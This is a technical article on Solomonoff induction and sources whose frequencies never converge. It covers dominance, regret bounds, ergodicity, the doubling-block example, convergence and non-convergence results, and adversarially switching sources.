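# Solomonoff induction and sources whose frequencies never converge

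## What does it mean for a source to have no stable frequencies, and for a predictor to be fooled?

Solomonoff induction is a theoretical method for predicting how a sequence of symbols continues. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it mathematically rigorous around 1970. The method assigns a weight to every computer program that might be producing the sequence, with more weight at the start on programs with short descriptions. After each symbol, it moves weight towards the programs that have predicted well. No computer can carry out the method exactly, but theorists study it as an ideal, and some regard it as a solution to the philosophical problem of induction, the problem of what justifies conclusions about unobserved cases.

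Several kinds of source might fool a predictor this general. In one kind, the share of 1s among the first n symbols keeps rising and falling without approaching a limit, so no single number describes the long run. Other candidates are sources that statisticians call non-ergodic and sources designed around the predictor's own forecasts. These kinds are easy to confuse. "Fooled" can also mean several things, since a forecaster can miss the true probabilities, guess wrong, lose to a rival or misjudge frequencies, and one of these failures can occur without the others.

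### Prediction, measures and M

A source emits an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. Before each symbol, a predictor uses all the symbols so far to assign a probability that the next one is 1. Sterkenburg (2026) uses this setting in *Solomonoff Induction*. Many other learning problems can be translated into it, so it is more general than it looks.

A probability measure μ describes a source by assigning to each finite string x the probability μ(x) that the sequence begins with x. The empty string has probability 1, and the probabilities of the two continuations of x sum to the probability of x, so μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x). The forecast probability of a 1 after x is μ(x1)/μ(x). For a fair coin, every string of length n has probability 2^(−n). A single fixed sequence is also a source, and its measure assigns probability 1 to each of its beginnings and 0 to every other string. A measure is computable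 if some program can calculate its values to any precision.

This equality can fail when a program produces the sequence, because the program may print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another. Suppose a program takes coin flips as its input, and let ν(x) be the probability that its output begins with x. Runs that stall right after x count towards ν(x) but not towards ν(x0) or ν(x1). If a tenth of the runs that print x stall there, the probabilities of the two possible next symbols after x sum to 0.9. The equality therefore weakens to ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x), and a function of this kind is called a semimeasure. The semimeasures that arise from programs in this way are exactly the lower semicomputable ones, meaning that a program can list better and better underestimates of ν(x) that converge to the right value, though in general nobody can tell how far off the current estimate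 is.

The weights come from Kolmogorov complexity. K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so K(ν) measures how much it takes to specify the semimeasure ν. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, give several definitions of Solomonoff's predictor that agree up to a constant factor. The most convenient is a weighted mixture:

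M(x) = the sum of 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x) over all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν.

M's probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x). Because M is only a semimeasure, its probabilities for 0 and 1 can sum to less than one. A variant called normalised M rescales them to sum to one.

Every term in the sum is at least zero. Dropping all of them but one leaves an inequality called dominance:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x), for every string x.

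The factor 2^(−K(ν)) may be tiny, but it does not shrink as x grows longer. Sterkenburg argues that M predicts well because of dominance, and that its better-known preference for short programs adds little to the explanation.

Scoring predictors by log loss turns dominance into a statement about performance. Log loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that occurred. A forecast of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit whichever symbol occurs. A forecast of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.014 bits if it comes true and 6.6 bits if it does not. The probabilities that a predictor μ gives to the successive symbols of a string x multiply to μ(x), so its total loss on x is −log μ(x). Regret is one predictor's total loss minus a rival's on the same string. For M against a computable measure μ, it equals log(μ(x)/M(x)), which by dominance is at most K(μ). If a rival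 takes 100 bits to describe, M's total loss never exceeds the rival's by more than 100 bits on any sequence, however long.

The opposite comparison, how far M can get ahead of μ, defines randomness. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if it passes every effective statistical test for μ, including the law of large numbers. Levin found an equivalent criterion for computable μ, that there is a constant c such that M never exceeds c · μ on any beginning of the sequence. This means M never gets more than log c bits ahead of the true source in total loss. Gács proves in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) that almost every sequence from μ behaves this way. The strings at which M first exceeds 2^m times μ do not extend one another, so their M-values sum to at most 1 and their μ-probabilities sum to less than 2^(−m). The chance that M ever gets more than m bits ahead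 therefore goes to zero as m grows. Together with dominance, this means that on a μ-random sequence the total losses of M and μ always stay within a fixed number of bits of each other.

### A sequence whose frequencies swing for ever

The frequency of 1s in an infinite sequence is a limit, which may not exist. Dawid points out in *On Individual Risk* (2014) that nobody can observe infinitely many coin tosses, so the existence of a limiting frequency is an assumption, although experience with repeated trials gives it some support.

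The simplest sequence that violates the assumption consists of blocks, each twice as long as the last and alternating between the two symbols:

0, 11, 0000, 11111111, and so on.

The symbol at position n is 1 exactly when n has an even number of binary digits. The share of 1s at the end of each block is as follows.

| Symbols so far | Last block | Number of 1s | Share of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0s | 0 | 0 |
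| 3 | 1s | 2 | 0.667 |
| 7 | 0s | 2 | 0.286 |
| 15 | 1s | 10 | 0.667 |
| 31 | 0s | 10 | 0.323 |
| 63 | 1s | 42 | 0.667 |
| 127 | 0s | 42 | 0.331 |

A block of length 2^k brings the total to 2^(k+1) − 1 symbols. If it is a block of 1s, the number of 1s so far is 2 + 8 + 32 + … + 2^k, which is exactly two thirds of that total. The next block of 0s is one symbol longer than the whole sequence before it, so the share of 1s falls to just under 1/3. The following block of 1s raises it back to 2/3, and this cycle repeats forever, so the share never converges.

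The share keeps swinging because each block is longer than the entire sequence before it. Long runs alone would not have this effect. If the block lengths were 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the runs would still grow without limit, but the fraction of the sequence taken up by each new block would shrink toward zero, and the share would converge to 1/2.

The share of whole numbers that begin with the digit 1 also never settles. Among the numbers from 1 to 9, it is 1/9. The numbers from 10 to 19 all begin with 1, so among the first 19 the share rises to 11/19, or 0.58. By 99 it is back to 1/9, by 199 it is 0.558, and by 999 it is 1/9 again. Kontorovich and Miller, in *Benford's Law, Values of L-functions and the 3x+1 Problem*, use this set as an example of one whose density does not exist, because the share oscillates forever, with a lower limit of 1/9 and an upper limit of 5/9.

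Nobody would call either example unpredictable. A child could continue the doubling blocks after seeing five of them.

### Non-ergodic is not the same as non-convergent

A source is stationary if shifting the starting point changes none of its probabilities. For instance, the chance of seeing 0110 at positions 1 to 4 equals the chance of seeing it at positions 1001 to 1004. Suppose someone secretly picks one of two coins by a fair draw and tosses it forever, where one coin lands 1 with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.8. This source is stationary, and the chance of a 1 at every position is 0.55. But the share of 1s in a run almost surely approaches either 0.3 or 0.8, with equal probability, rather than 0.55.

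Birkhoff's ergodic theorem guarantees that the long-run averages of a stationary source converge with probability 1. Dębowski (2019), in *Ergodic Properties for Stationary Measures*, proves it in a form that lets the limit vary from run to run, as it does with the two coins. The shift-invariant events that hold in a run determine its limit. These are events that stay true or false when one deletes the first symbol. "The share of 1s approaches 0.3" is such an event, and here it has probability 1/2. In an ergodic source every shift-invariant event has probability 0 or 1, so almost all runs share the same limits. Shalizi's lecture notes *Ergodicity* use symbols to distinguish the claim that almost every run has some limit from the stronger claim that almost every run has the same limit. A non-ergodic stationary source satisfies the first claim but can fail the second.

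Dębowski also shows that every stationary source is a mixture of ergodic ones. A non-ergodic stationary source therefore amounts to drawing an ergodic source at random, keeping the choice hidden, and running it. The standard example is a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. If all biases are equally likely, then after k ones in n symbols, the correct probability that the next symbol is a one is (k + 1)/(n + 2). This is Laplace's rule, and on almost every run it converges to the coin's actual bias.

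A source's frequencies can converge even if the source is not stationary. A source that always emits 010101… is not stationary, because a 1 is impossible at position 1 and certain at position 2, but its share of 1s converges to 1/2. Convergence requires a weaker condition, called asymptotic mean stationarity. A source meets it if, for every event, the probability of that event averaged over the first n starting points approaches a limit as n grows. For 010101…, the probability of a 1 alternates between 0 and 1, so its average approaches 1/2.

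The long-run averages of all bounded measurements converge if and only if the source is asymptotically mean stationary (Gray, 2009, *Ergodic Theorems*). A bounded measurement is any quantity read off the sequence from the current position onwards that stays within fixed limits, such as whether the next symbol is 1 or whether the next three are 101. Gray and Kieffer (1980), in *Asymptotically Mean Stationary Measures*, had earlier established necessary and sufficient conditions for the ergodic theorem to hold. Schönhuth (2008), in *The ergodic decomposition of asymptotically mean stationary random sources*, remarks that anyone who expects the relative frequencies of a real process to converge is implicitly assuming asymptotic mean stationarity.

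The word "all" in Gray's statement matters because a source can lie outside the class even when its share of 1s converges. If the doubling blocks are filled alternately with the patterns 0101… and 00110011…, the share of 1s converges to 1/2, but the share of positions at which two 1s stand side by side does not converge. It is 0 within the first pattern and 1/4 within the second, so the running share swings between 1/12 and 1/6. Replacing each symbol with a code word does not bring the source into the class either, as long as no code word begins another. *Word-Valued Sources* (2009) proves that under this condition the recoded source is asymptotically mean stationary if and only if the original was.

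| Source | Stationary | Asymptotically mean stationary | Long-run share of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | yes, and ergodic | yes | 1/2 on almost every run |
| Coin of unknown bias | yes, but not ergodic | yes | converges, to a limit that varies by run |
| 010101… | no | yes | 1/2 |
| Doubling blocks | no | no | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 |

Shalizi's companion chapter, also called *Ergodicity*, defines an ergodic source by the zero-or-one condition alone, and notes that most authorities also require stationarity. A source that always emits the same sequence gives every event probability 0 or 1, including shift-invariant events. The doubling blocks are therefore ergodic under Shalizi's definition, even though they have no limiting frequency, but not if stationarity is also required. From here on, "ergodic" means that a source meets both conditions.

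### Four senses of "fooled"

Laplace's rule is a good example of a predictor that can be fooled, because it is exactly right for a coin of unknown bias, yet the doubling blocks fool it in every sense worth distinguishing.

Most of the theory concerns whether a predictor's forecasts approach the source's probabilities. A predictor succeeds in this sense if, with probability 1 under the source, the gap between its forecast and the source's probability for the next symbol shrinks to zero. Solomonoff proved that M succeeds for every computable measure. Laplace's rule fails on the doubling blocks, where the source's probabilities are always 0 or 1 but the rule's forecasts eventually oscillate between about 1/3 and 2/3.

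A cruder test treats the symbol each forecast makes more likely as a guess, and counts the wrong guesses. Laplace's rule enters each block having seen about twice as many of the wrong symbol as of the right one. The counts become equal only after roughly the first third of the block, and every guess until then is wrong. Making infinitely many mistakes doesn't in itself show that a predictor is bad, since anyone who bets on a fair coin does the same, even with perfect knowledge of the coin. But the probability that a given predictor guesses a fair coin wrong every time is zero, so making it always wrong takes a source designed for the purpose. Sterkenburg describes how to design one against any computable predictor. The source calculates the predictor's forecast, then emits a symbol to which the forecast gave a probability of at most 1/2.

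Regret compares the predictor with rival predictors instead of with the truth, so it applies even when no probability measure describes the source. A predictor is fooled in this sense if its regret against some computable rival grows without bound. The total loss of Laplace's rule depends only on the counts of 0s and 1s. On the doubling blocks, its long-run average loss is between 0.92 and 1 bit per symbol, hardly better than forecasting 1/2 every time. A rival that follows the block rule loses nothing, so the regret of Laplace's rule grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. A predictor can have low regret without being accurate. On a fair coin, even the best possible predictor loses one bit on every symbol, and a predictor that matches it has zero regret.

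The remaining sense is about calibration, the agreement between forecasts and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is calibrated, a 1 follows about 60 per cent of the time when the forecaster gives it a probability of 0.6. Whether Laplace's rule meets this standard on the doubling blocks has no settled answer, because the share of 1s among the occasions when its forecast is close to 0.6 swings forever between roughly 0.53 and 0.82.

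A predictor can fail in some of these ways and not others. A forecaster who says 1/2 at every step of 010101… is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts never approach the source's probabilities, and the regret against a predictor that alternates correctly grows by one bit per symbol. Solomonoff's theorem holds with probability 1, so it allows exceptions whose total probability under the source is zero. Hutter and Muchnik constructed one, using a sequence that is Martin-Löf random for the fair coin and a universal semimeasure, dominant in the same way as M, whose forecasts on that sequence do not converge to 1/2. Its regret against the fair coin still stays bounded because of dominance.

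## Does Solomonoff's guarantee assume that frequencies converge?

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that M's forecasts approach the true probabilities of any computable source, whether or not its frequencies converge, and the theorem also bounds the total error. The proof is short enough to check line by line, and it does not assume the repeated trials or stable averages that many results in statistics need.

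### The theorem and its proof

Let μ be the computable measure that describes the source. At each step, let p be the probability that μ gives to a 1, given the symbols so far, and let q be M's forecast at the same moment. The squared error of that forecast is (q − p)². Solomonoff's theorem bounds the sum of these errors over all time, averaged over the sequences that the source might produce:

expected sum of (q − p)² over all steps ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ) ≈ 0.35 · K(μ).

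*On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) gives the bound with an extra constant that depends on the version of M. For the mixture with weights 2^(−K(ν)), the constant is zero. If a source has a 100-bit description, the expected total squared error over the infinite sequence is at most 34.7. A forecast that misses by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such misses is below 3,466.

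The proof starts from dominance, M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x). Taking natural logarithms turns this into

ln(μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ K(μ) · ln 2.

The inequality holds for every string that μ can produce, so it also holds for the average over all strings of length n, weighted by their probability under μ.

The next step splits that average into single forecasts. Both μ(x) and M(x) are products of forecasts for the successive symbols, apart from a factor of at most 1 in M(x) for the empty string, which only helps. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore a sum of n terms, one for each symbol. Given the past, the average value of one term is

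D = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This quantity is the relative entropy, which measures how far the forecast q is from the truth p. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. The splitting is called the chain rule for relative entropy. It implies that the expected sum of D over the first n steps is at most K(μ) · ln 2 for every n.

Pinsker's inequality then turns the bound on relative entropy into a bound on squared error, since D is always at least 2(q − p)². If the true probability is 0.5 and the forecast is 0.6, for instance, D is 0.0204 and 2(q − p)² is 0.02. M's two probabilities may sum to less than one, which makes its probability for a 0 smaller than 1 − q. This increases D, so the inequality still holds. Dividing by two gives the theorem. Convergence follows because a sum of non-negative terms is finite with probability 1 if its expected value is finite, and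 the terms must shrink to zero if their sum is finite.

Solomonoff's proof does not require stationarity or ergodicity, because no step compares one position in the sequence with another or pools evidence across positions. Dominance is a statement about one string at a time. The chain rule is an identity that holds however strongly each symbol depends on the past. Pinsker's inequality concerns two numbers at a single moment. By contrast, a statistician who estimates a coin's bias pools the evidence from different tosses, which makes sense only if something stays the same between them.

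The guarantee does require μ to belong to the class over which M is a mixture. Hutter calls this the essential assumption and notes that a larger class makes it less restrictive. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) makes the same assumption, that the data come from an unknown source in a known countable class, in a setting that explicitly includes non-ergodic environments. The proof also requires M to obey the rules of probability closely enough for the chain rule to be exact. Hutter points out that 2^(−K(x)) does not, so it cannot simply replace M in the proof, even though it is roughly the same size as M(x).

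Hutter and Muchnik prove a sharper version that also bounds the probability of a large total error. They measure error by the Hellinger distance, which adds up the squared differences between the square roots of the two forecasters' probabilities. A forecast of 0.6 when the truth is 0.5 has an error of about 0.01. They assume only that μ is a measure and that the predictor assigns every string at least w times its probability under μ. If w is 2^(−100), the expected number of errors of that size or larger is at most about 6,900, and the chance of more than about 8,900 is below 1 in 20,000.

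### A random source whose frequencies swing

The doubling blocks contain no randomness, so they test only part of the theorem. A noisy version that tests the rest keeps the same block boundaries but decides each symbol by a coin toss. The probability of a 1 is 0.2 in the blocks that were all 0s and 0.8 in the blocks that were all 1s. On almost every run, the share of 1s swings between 0.4 and 0.6 forever. The theorem applies to this source because a short program can calculate all of its probabilities.

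M's forecasts therefore approach 0.2 in one kind of block and 0.8 in the other. The theorem covers every position, including the first symbol of each block, where the true probability jumps before the new block has provided any evidence. So M's forecasts must eventually jump at the right moments too. They can because the block lengths follow a rule, and M gives positive weight to a program containing that rule.

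Laplace's rule, which forecasts roughly the share of 1s so far, does much worse. That share is about 0.6 when a block with probability 0.2 begins and about 0.4 when a block with probability 0.8 begins, so the forecast is off by about 0.4 each time. These errors never shrink, so the sum of their squares is infinite.

### A guarantee for every single sequence

Solomonoff's theorem describes averages over the sequences a source might produce, whereas the regret bound that follows from dominance holds for every finite sequence. Sterkenburg states this bound for any mixture over a countable pool of predictors. If a predictor starts with weight w, the mixture's regret against it in log loss is at most −log w. The bound assumes nothing about where the symbols come from, so it holds whether or not their frequencies converge.

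Suppose M gives the doubling-block sequence a weight of 2^(−100). The predictor that follows the block rule gives every symbol probability 1 and loses nothing, so M loses at most 100 bits on the whole infinite sequence. M loses at least 1 bit each time it gives the true symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 100 times. A probability of 0.9 or less means a loss of at least 0.152 bits, so that can happen at most 657 times, and a probability of 0.99 or less can occur at most 6,896 times. Because the total loss is finite, the loss per symbol goes to zero and M's probability for the true symbol goes to 1.

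Laplace's rule has no such limit on this sequence. It keeps making wrong guesses in the first third of every block, and its average loss returns to about 0.918 bits per symbol at the end of every block. A forecaster who knew the final share of 1s in advance and forecast it at every step would lose about as much.

Counting frequencies can still work well here with a small change in what the rule counts. One copy of Laplace's rule counts only the symbols that follow a 0, and another counts only those that follow a 1. Within a block, every symbol is followed by itself, so both copies soon assign high probability to repetition and miss only at the boundaries between blocks. The table compares the predictors after 20 blocks, or 1,048,575 symbols.

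| Predictor | Total log loss | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | about 963,000 bits | about 350,000 |
| Laplace's rule, with separate counts after a 0 and after a 1 | about 360 bits | about 20 |
| M, if the block rule has weight 2^(−100) | at most 100 bits | at most 100 |

The two-count rule works because the share of symbols that repeat their predecessor converges to 1, even though the share of 1s does not converge. Rules that count every past symbol equally and ignore order fail on the doubling blocks. The two-count rule's loss still grows slowly, because it gives each new block boundary a low probability, whereas M's loss never reaches 100 bits. Both the two-count rule and the exact block rule have positive weight in M, so M's loss can never exceed either rule's loss by more than a fixed number of bits.

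The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended a rule of the kind that fails here. As Sterkenburg recounts, Reichenbach's "straight rule" projects the observed frequency into the future, and he defended it on the grounds that it succeeds whenever a limiting relative frequency exists. The doubling blocks have no such limit. The guarantee for M instead requires that some predictor in the mixture does well, which can happen with or without a limiting frequency.

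### Coins of unknown bias

Solomonoff's theorem also covers non-ergodic sources, provided that a program can calculate their probabilities. For the source that secretly picks one of two coins, with biases 0.3 and 0.8, the measure is the average of the two coins' measures, which is easy to compute. This measure's forecast for the next symbol starts at 0.55 and moves towards the chosen coin's bias as the tosses come in. By the theorem, M's forecasts approach the measure's forecasts, so they converge to that bias too.

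A coin whose bias is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 is a harder case, because the true coin is almost certainly missing from M's class. The class contains only coins with computable biases, and there are countably many of these, so the chance of drawing one is zero. But the class also contains the uniform mixture of all the coins, which is simple to compute. This mixture gives a string of length n with k ones the probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and its forecasts are those of Laplace's rule. With probability 1, M's forecasts approach Laplace's, and Laplace's approach the true bias.

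Because the true coin is missing from M's mixture, M's regret against it may grow without limit, but the regret per toss goes to zero. *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) uses a similar mixture of coins, the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, which gives extra weight to biases near 0 and 1. On any string of length n, the estimator's total loss is at most ½ log n + 1 bits above that of the best constant forecast chosen with hindsight. M's loss exceeds the estimator's by at most a constant, so it exceeds the true coin's by at most about ½ log n bits plus that constant. For a million tosses, ½ log n is about 10 bits.

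The doubling blocks and the hidden coin can also occur together. Suppose a fair draw determines at the start whether a source tosses a fair coin for ever or emits the doubling blocks. The source then has no guaranteed limiting frequency, and its long-run behaviour varies from run to run. Its measure is still computable, and M's forecasts converge to the correct probabilities in both cases.

### How slowly the errors disappear

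A finite total error does not determine when the errors occur, and no program can predict this for M. The difficulty appears even on a computable sequence with no randomness. For each position n in such a sequence, there is an altered copy that matches it before n, has the opposite symbol at n, and continues with 0s. Describing the altered copy takes only the original program, the number n and a few fixed instructions, so its complexity is at most K(n) plus a constant. By dominance, M gives the copy's beginning through position n a probability of at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)). The probability M forecasts for the wrong symbol at n is therefore at least that large.

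Hutter and Muchnik show that for the sequence 0000…, M's probability of a 1 after n − 1 zeros is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. This probability is higher when n has a shorter description. Most numbers near a million need about 20 bits or more, but 2^20 = 1,048,576 has a much shorter description, as do all very large powers of 2 relative to their size. M's probability of another 0 therefore dips at such positions, even long after the pattern is obvious.

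Because of these dips, M does not converge at any computable rate. Let f(n) be a computable function that falls to zero, however slowly. For each m, a program can search for the first n at which f(n) is below 2^(−m). Describing that n requires only m and the search program, which take about 2 log m bits plus a constant. M's doubt at that position is then at least of the order of 1/m², which for large m is far greater than 2^(−m). The doubt therefore exceeds f(n) infinitely often. It follows that no program can take a desired level of accuracy and return a position after which M is guaranteed to stay within it.

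*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a common description of Solomonoff's theorem, that the expected squared error at step n converges to zero faster than 1/n. This holds for typical steps, because errors that stayed above 1/n would have an infinite sum, but it does not hold for every step. On the sequence of all 0s, the squared error when n is a power of 2 is at least of the order of 1/(log n)⁴, which is far larger than 1/n for large n.

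Slow convergence doesn't raise the number of serious mistakes. On the doubling blocks, M still fails no more than 100 times to give the true symbol a probability above 1/2. But even after M has performed perfectly for a billion symbols, an observer has no computable way to tell whether it will make another such mistake.

### Random sequences on which the forecasts never settle

The theorem is also limited because it holds only with probability 1, which allows exceptions. Hutter and Muchnik's exception is Martin-Löf random for the fair coin, so not every exception is atypical in a recognisable way.

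The sequence α is built one symbol at a time. The next symbol is 0 if M gives the string extended by 0 a probability of at most 2^(−n), where n is the extended string's length, and otherwise it is 1. M's probability for the first n symbols therefore never exceeds 2^(−n), the probability a fair coin gives them, so α is Martin-Löf random.

No program computes α, but one can approximate it by listing better and better underestimates of M and applying the same construction to each. The resulting sequences approach α and only ever move later in dictionary order. Hutter and Muchnik use these approximations to define a semimeasure ν that spreads fair-coin probability over the strings that come before the current approximation. When the next symbol of α is 0, the string that continues with a 1 comes later than α, so ν never gives it any probability and predicts the 0 with certainty. If the symbol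 after that is a 1, ν also gives the string ending in that 0 at least half as much probability as M does.

The mixture 8/9 ν + 1/9 M is still universal, because it contains M with a fixed positive weight. Wherever α continues with 01, it gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3, although the fair coin gives it 1/2. The pattern 01 occurs with a fixed frequency in any sequence that is random for the fair coin, so the forecasts never converge to 1/2.

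The predictor's probabilities are wrong at these steps, but they favour the symbol that actually comes. Each time, the predictor gains at least 0.415 bits over a fair-coin forecast. No universal predictor can get more than a fixed number of bits ahead on a random sequence, so it must lose these gains at other steps. Its forecasts therefore keep straying from 1/2 in both directions.

Unstable frequencies do not cause this failure. As Lattimore and Hutter note, every sequence that is random for the fair coin is normal, meaning each finite pattern occurs in it with the expected frequency. The share of 1s in α converges to 1/2, as does the share among the symbols that follow any given pattern.

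Hutter and Muchnik left open whether some other choice of M would avoid the problem. Lattimore and Hutter proved that, under the usual definitions, none does. For every universal mixture, whatever its weights, there is a sequence that is Martin-Löf random for the fair coin but on which the mixture's forecasts do not converge to 1/2. Their proof again uses α. If the forecasts did converge to 1/2 on it, one could compress α, which is impossible for a random sequence. The journal version, *On Martin-Löf (non-)convergence of Solomonoff's universal mixture* (2015), strengthens the result. It shows that the forecasts miss 1/2 by more than some fixed amount at a set of positions whose share of the sequence does not shrink to zero, and that normalising the mixture does not help.

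The proof covers M defined with weights of 2^(−K(ν)). It also covers Solomonoff's version, defined by feeding coin flips to a universal machine, because a representation theorem that Sterkenburg sets out shows that these machine-based predictors are mixtures too. The proof left open whether a universal semimeasure that is not a mixture could converge on every random sequence. Some do, but they are not what people usually mean by Solomonoff induction.

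Some predictors avoid this defect but give up something else. Hutter and Muchnik show that a mixture over computable measures alone converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence, but no program can even approximate this mixture. They also construct a lower semicomputable semimeasure that converges on all these sequences, though it does not dominate the whole class as M does. Lattimore and Hutter add that it was unknown how fast such alternatives converge. They also report Kenshi Miyabe's result that every universal semimeasure, including M, converges on sequences that meet a stricter standard called 2-randomness, which in effect allows the randomness tests to use a solution to the halting problem.

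Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, extended Hutter and Muchnik's argument from the fair coin to every computable measure whose forecasts stay at least some fixed distance from 0 and 1. The noisy doubling blocks meet this condition, since their true probabilities are always 0.2 or 0.8. So for this source too, there is a universal predictor whose forecasts fail to converge to the true probabilities on some Martin-Löf random sequence. As with the fair coin, the source has zero probability of producing such a sequence.

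## What happens when the source changes at times no program can compute?

M predicts the doubling blocks well because a short program can compute where each block ends. If no program can compute where the blocks end, the source is outside M's class and Solomonoff's theorem no longer applies. An attacker who knows M's forecasts can then end each block where those forecasts are most wrong.

### Waiting for confidence, then switching

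Suppose the attacker appends 1s until M gives the next 1 a probability above 0.9 and the share of 1s so far exceeds 2/3. The attacker then appends 0s until M gives the next 0 a probability above 0.9 and the share of 1s is below 1/3, and repeats this cycle forever.

Every run ends. If the attacker kept appending 1s forever, the sequence would be computable, because a program could store the finite part before the run and print 1s after it. M's probability for another 1 and the share of 1s would then both go to 1, so both conditions hold after finitely many steps. The same argument applies to runs of 0s.

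The share of 1s rises above 2/3 and falls below 1/3 infinitely often, so it never converges. Each time the source changes, M assigns the next symbol a probability below 0.1 and loses more than 3.3 bits. These losses add up without limit, whereas M's total loss on any computable sequence is finite, so no program computes this sequence. M's forecasts also never converge to the source's probabilities, which are always 0 or 1, so in this sense the attack works.

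### How often the share can swing

The damage is small because a large swing in the share of 1s takes many symbols. Suppose the share is a after n symbols, so the sequence contains (1 − a)n zeros. When the share has risen to b, the sequence still contains those zeros, and zeros make up a fraction 1 − b of it, so its length must be at least n(1 − a)/(1 − b). By the same reasoning about 1s, a fall from b to a multiplies the length by at least b/a.

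For swings between 1/3 and 2/3, both factors are 2. Each run at least doubles the length of the sequence, so a million symbols can hold at most 20 swings. Smaller swings can come more often. A million symbols can hold about 69 swings between 0.45 and 0.55, and about 345 between 0.49 and 0.51. But for any two fixed levels, the number of swings grows at most in proportion to log n. This limit follows from counting alone, so it holds for every sequence, including one that an adversary designs with full knowledge of M.

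### What each turn costs

Comparing M with a simple predictor shows how little M can lose. At position t, the predictor gives probability 1 − 1/t to a repeat of the last symbol and 1/t to a change. If the symbol never changes, the probabilities multiply to 1/n, so the predictor loses log n bits over n symbols. Each change at a position t adds about log t bits, which is roughly the length of t in binary.

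In a million symbols, the rival loses at most 230 bits. This includes log n bits for the steps without a turn and one bit for the first symbol. The rest comes from the 20 turns, which together add less than 20 × 20 = 400 bits because they cannot all come late. The last turn can add about 20 bits, but the one before it came at most halfway through and adds at most 19, and so on.

M's loss exceeds the rival's by at most the length of the rival's description. The table assumes that this takes 100 bits.

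| Symbols | Most turns possible | Upper limit on M's total loss | Per symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 166 bits | 0.17 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 330 bits | 0.00033 bits |
| 1,000,000,000 | 30 | 593 bits | 0.0000006 bits |

There are at most about log n turns in the first n symbols, and each adds at most about log n bits to M's loss, so the total loss is of order log² n and the average per symbol goes to zero. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit, so M makes at most 330 wrong guesses in the first million symbols.

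This result depends on M giving enough weight to late turns. Ryabko (2009), in *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes*, gives an example of a mixture that does not. For each k, the mixture has a component that is k zeros followed by 1s for ever, and the actual sequence is all 0s. If the weight of the kth component is proportional to 1/k², the mixture loses about 21 bits on a million zeros. With weights of 2^(−k), it loses 999,999 bits, because after every zero it still gives probability 1/2 to a turn at the next step. M's weights are of the first kind, because describing k takes at most about log k + 2 log log k bits, so the weight M gives to a turn at k falls only slightly faster than 1/k.

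### Noisy sources that switch between biases

The attacker can also hide the switches in random noise. The source tosses a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.8 until the share of 1s exceeds 0.6 and M's forecast of a 1 exceeds 0.75. It then tosses a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.2 until the share is below 0.4 and the forecast is below 0.25, switches back to the first coin, and repeats. Each stretch ends with probability 1, because M's forecasts would converge to the current coin's bias if the source never switched. Just after each switch, M's forecast differs from the true probability by more than 0.55.

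The counting bound allows at most about 34 turns in a million symbols, because each swing between 0.4 and 0.6 multiplies the length by at least 1.5. On a typical run the factor is close to 2, because a stretch with bias 0.8 still contains many 0s, and raising the share of 1s from 0.4 to 0.6 takes about as many new symbols as the sequence already has.

Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, analyse a predictor suited to this problem. It starts with a set of k forecasters and weighs them by past performance, as an ordinary mixture does. After step i it also takes a fraction of about 1/i of the total weight and redistributes it evenly, so a forecaster that has done badly can recover quickly when conditions change. Suppose someone divides a sequence of n symbols into m stretches and picks the best forecaster for each, with hindsight. The predictor's loss exceeds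 the loss of that choice by at most about

m · log k + m · log n + 1.4 bits.

The bound holds for every sequence and every set of switching times. With two forecasters, one that always predicts 0.8 and one that always predicts 0.2, choosing the better one for each stretch does at least as well as using the source's probabilities. For 21 stretches in a million symbols, the bound is 441 bits. M does worse by at most a constant number of bits.

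The falling rate of redistribution matters. Fixed Share, an older method, redistributes the same fraction at every step, and Koolen and de Rooij point out that a badly chosen fraction makes the regret grow in proportion to n. Nobody has to choose the rate for M, because it contains predictors with every computable redistribution schedule.

If the biases are also unknown, a predictor has to learn a new one after each switch. Locating a switch among a million symbols takes about 20 bits, and learning a bias takes up to 11, by the ½ log n + 1 bound for the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator. For 21 stretches this comes to about 650 bits. A predictor can approach this figure by averaging over every way of dividing the sequence into stretches, but the computing time then grows as n². *Partition Tree Weighting* (Veness, White and colleagues, 2012) reduces the time to order n log n by averaging over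 a smaller set of divisions, obtained by repeatedly cutting the sequence in half. A stretch that does not line up with these cuts has to be broken into up to about log n pieces, and the method learns the bias afresh in each. The paper's bound for the same case is about 3,800 bits, which is still below 0.004 bits per symbol.

### A bound for every source

These calculations are instances of a bound that holds for any source at all. Let μ be any measure, computable or not, and let ν be any computable model. Dominance holds for every string, wherever the string came from, so averaging its logarithm over the strings of length n that μ produces gives

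expected regret of M against μ ≤ K(ν) + D(μ, ν).

D(μ, ν) is the relative entropy over n symbols, now in bits. It equals the expected loss of ν minus the expected loss of the source's own probabilities. Since the inequality holds for every ν, M's expected regret is at most the smallest value the sum takes for any computable model.

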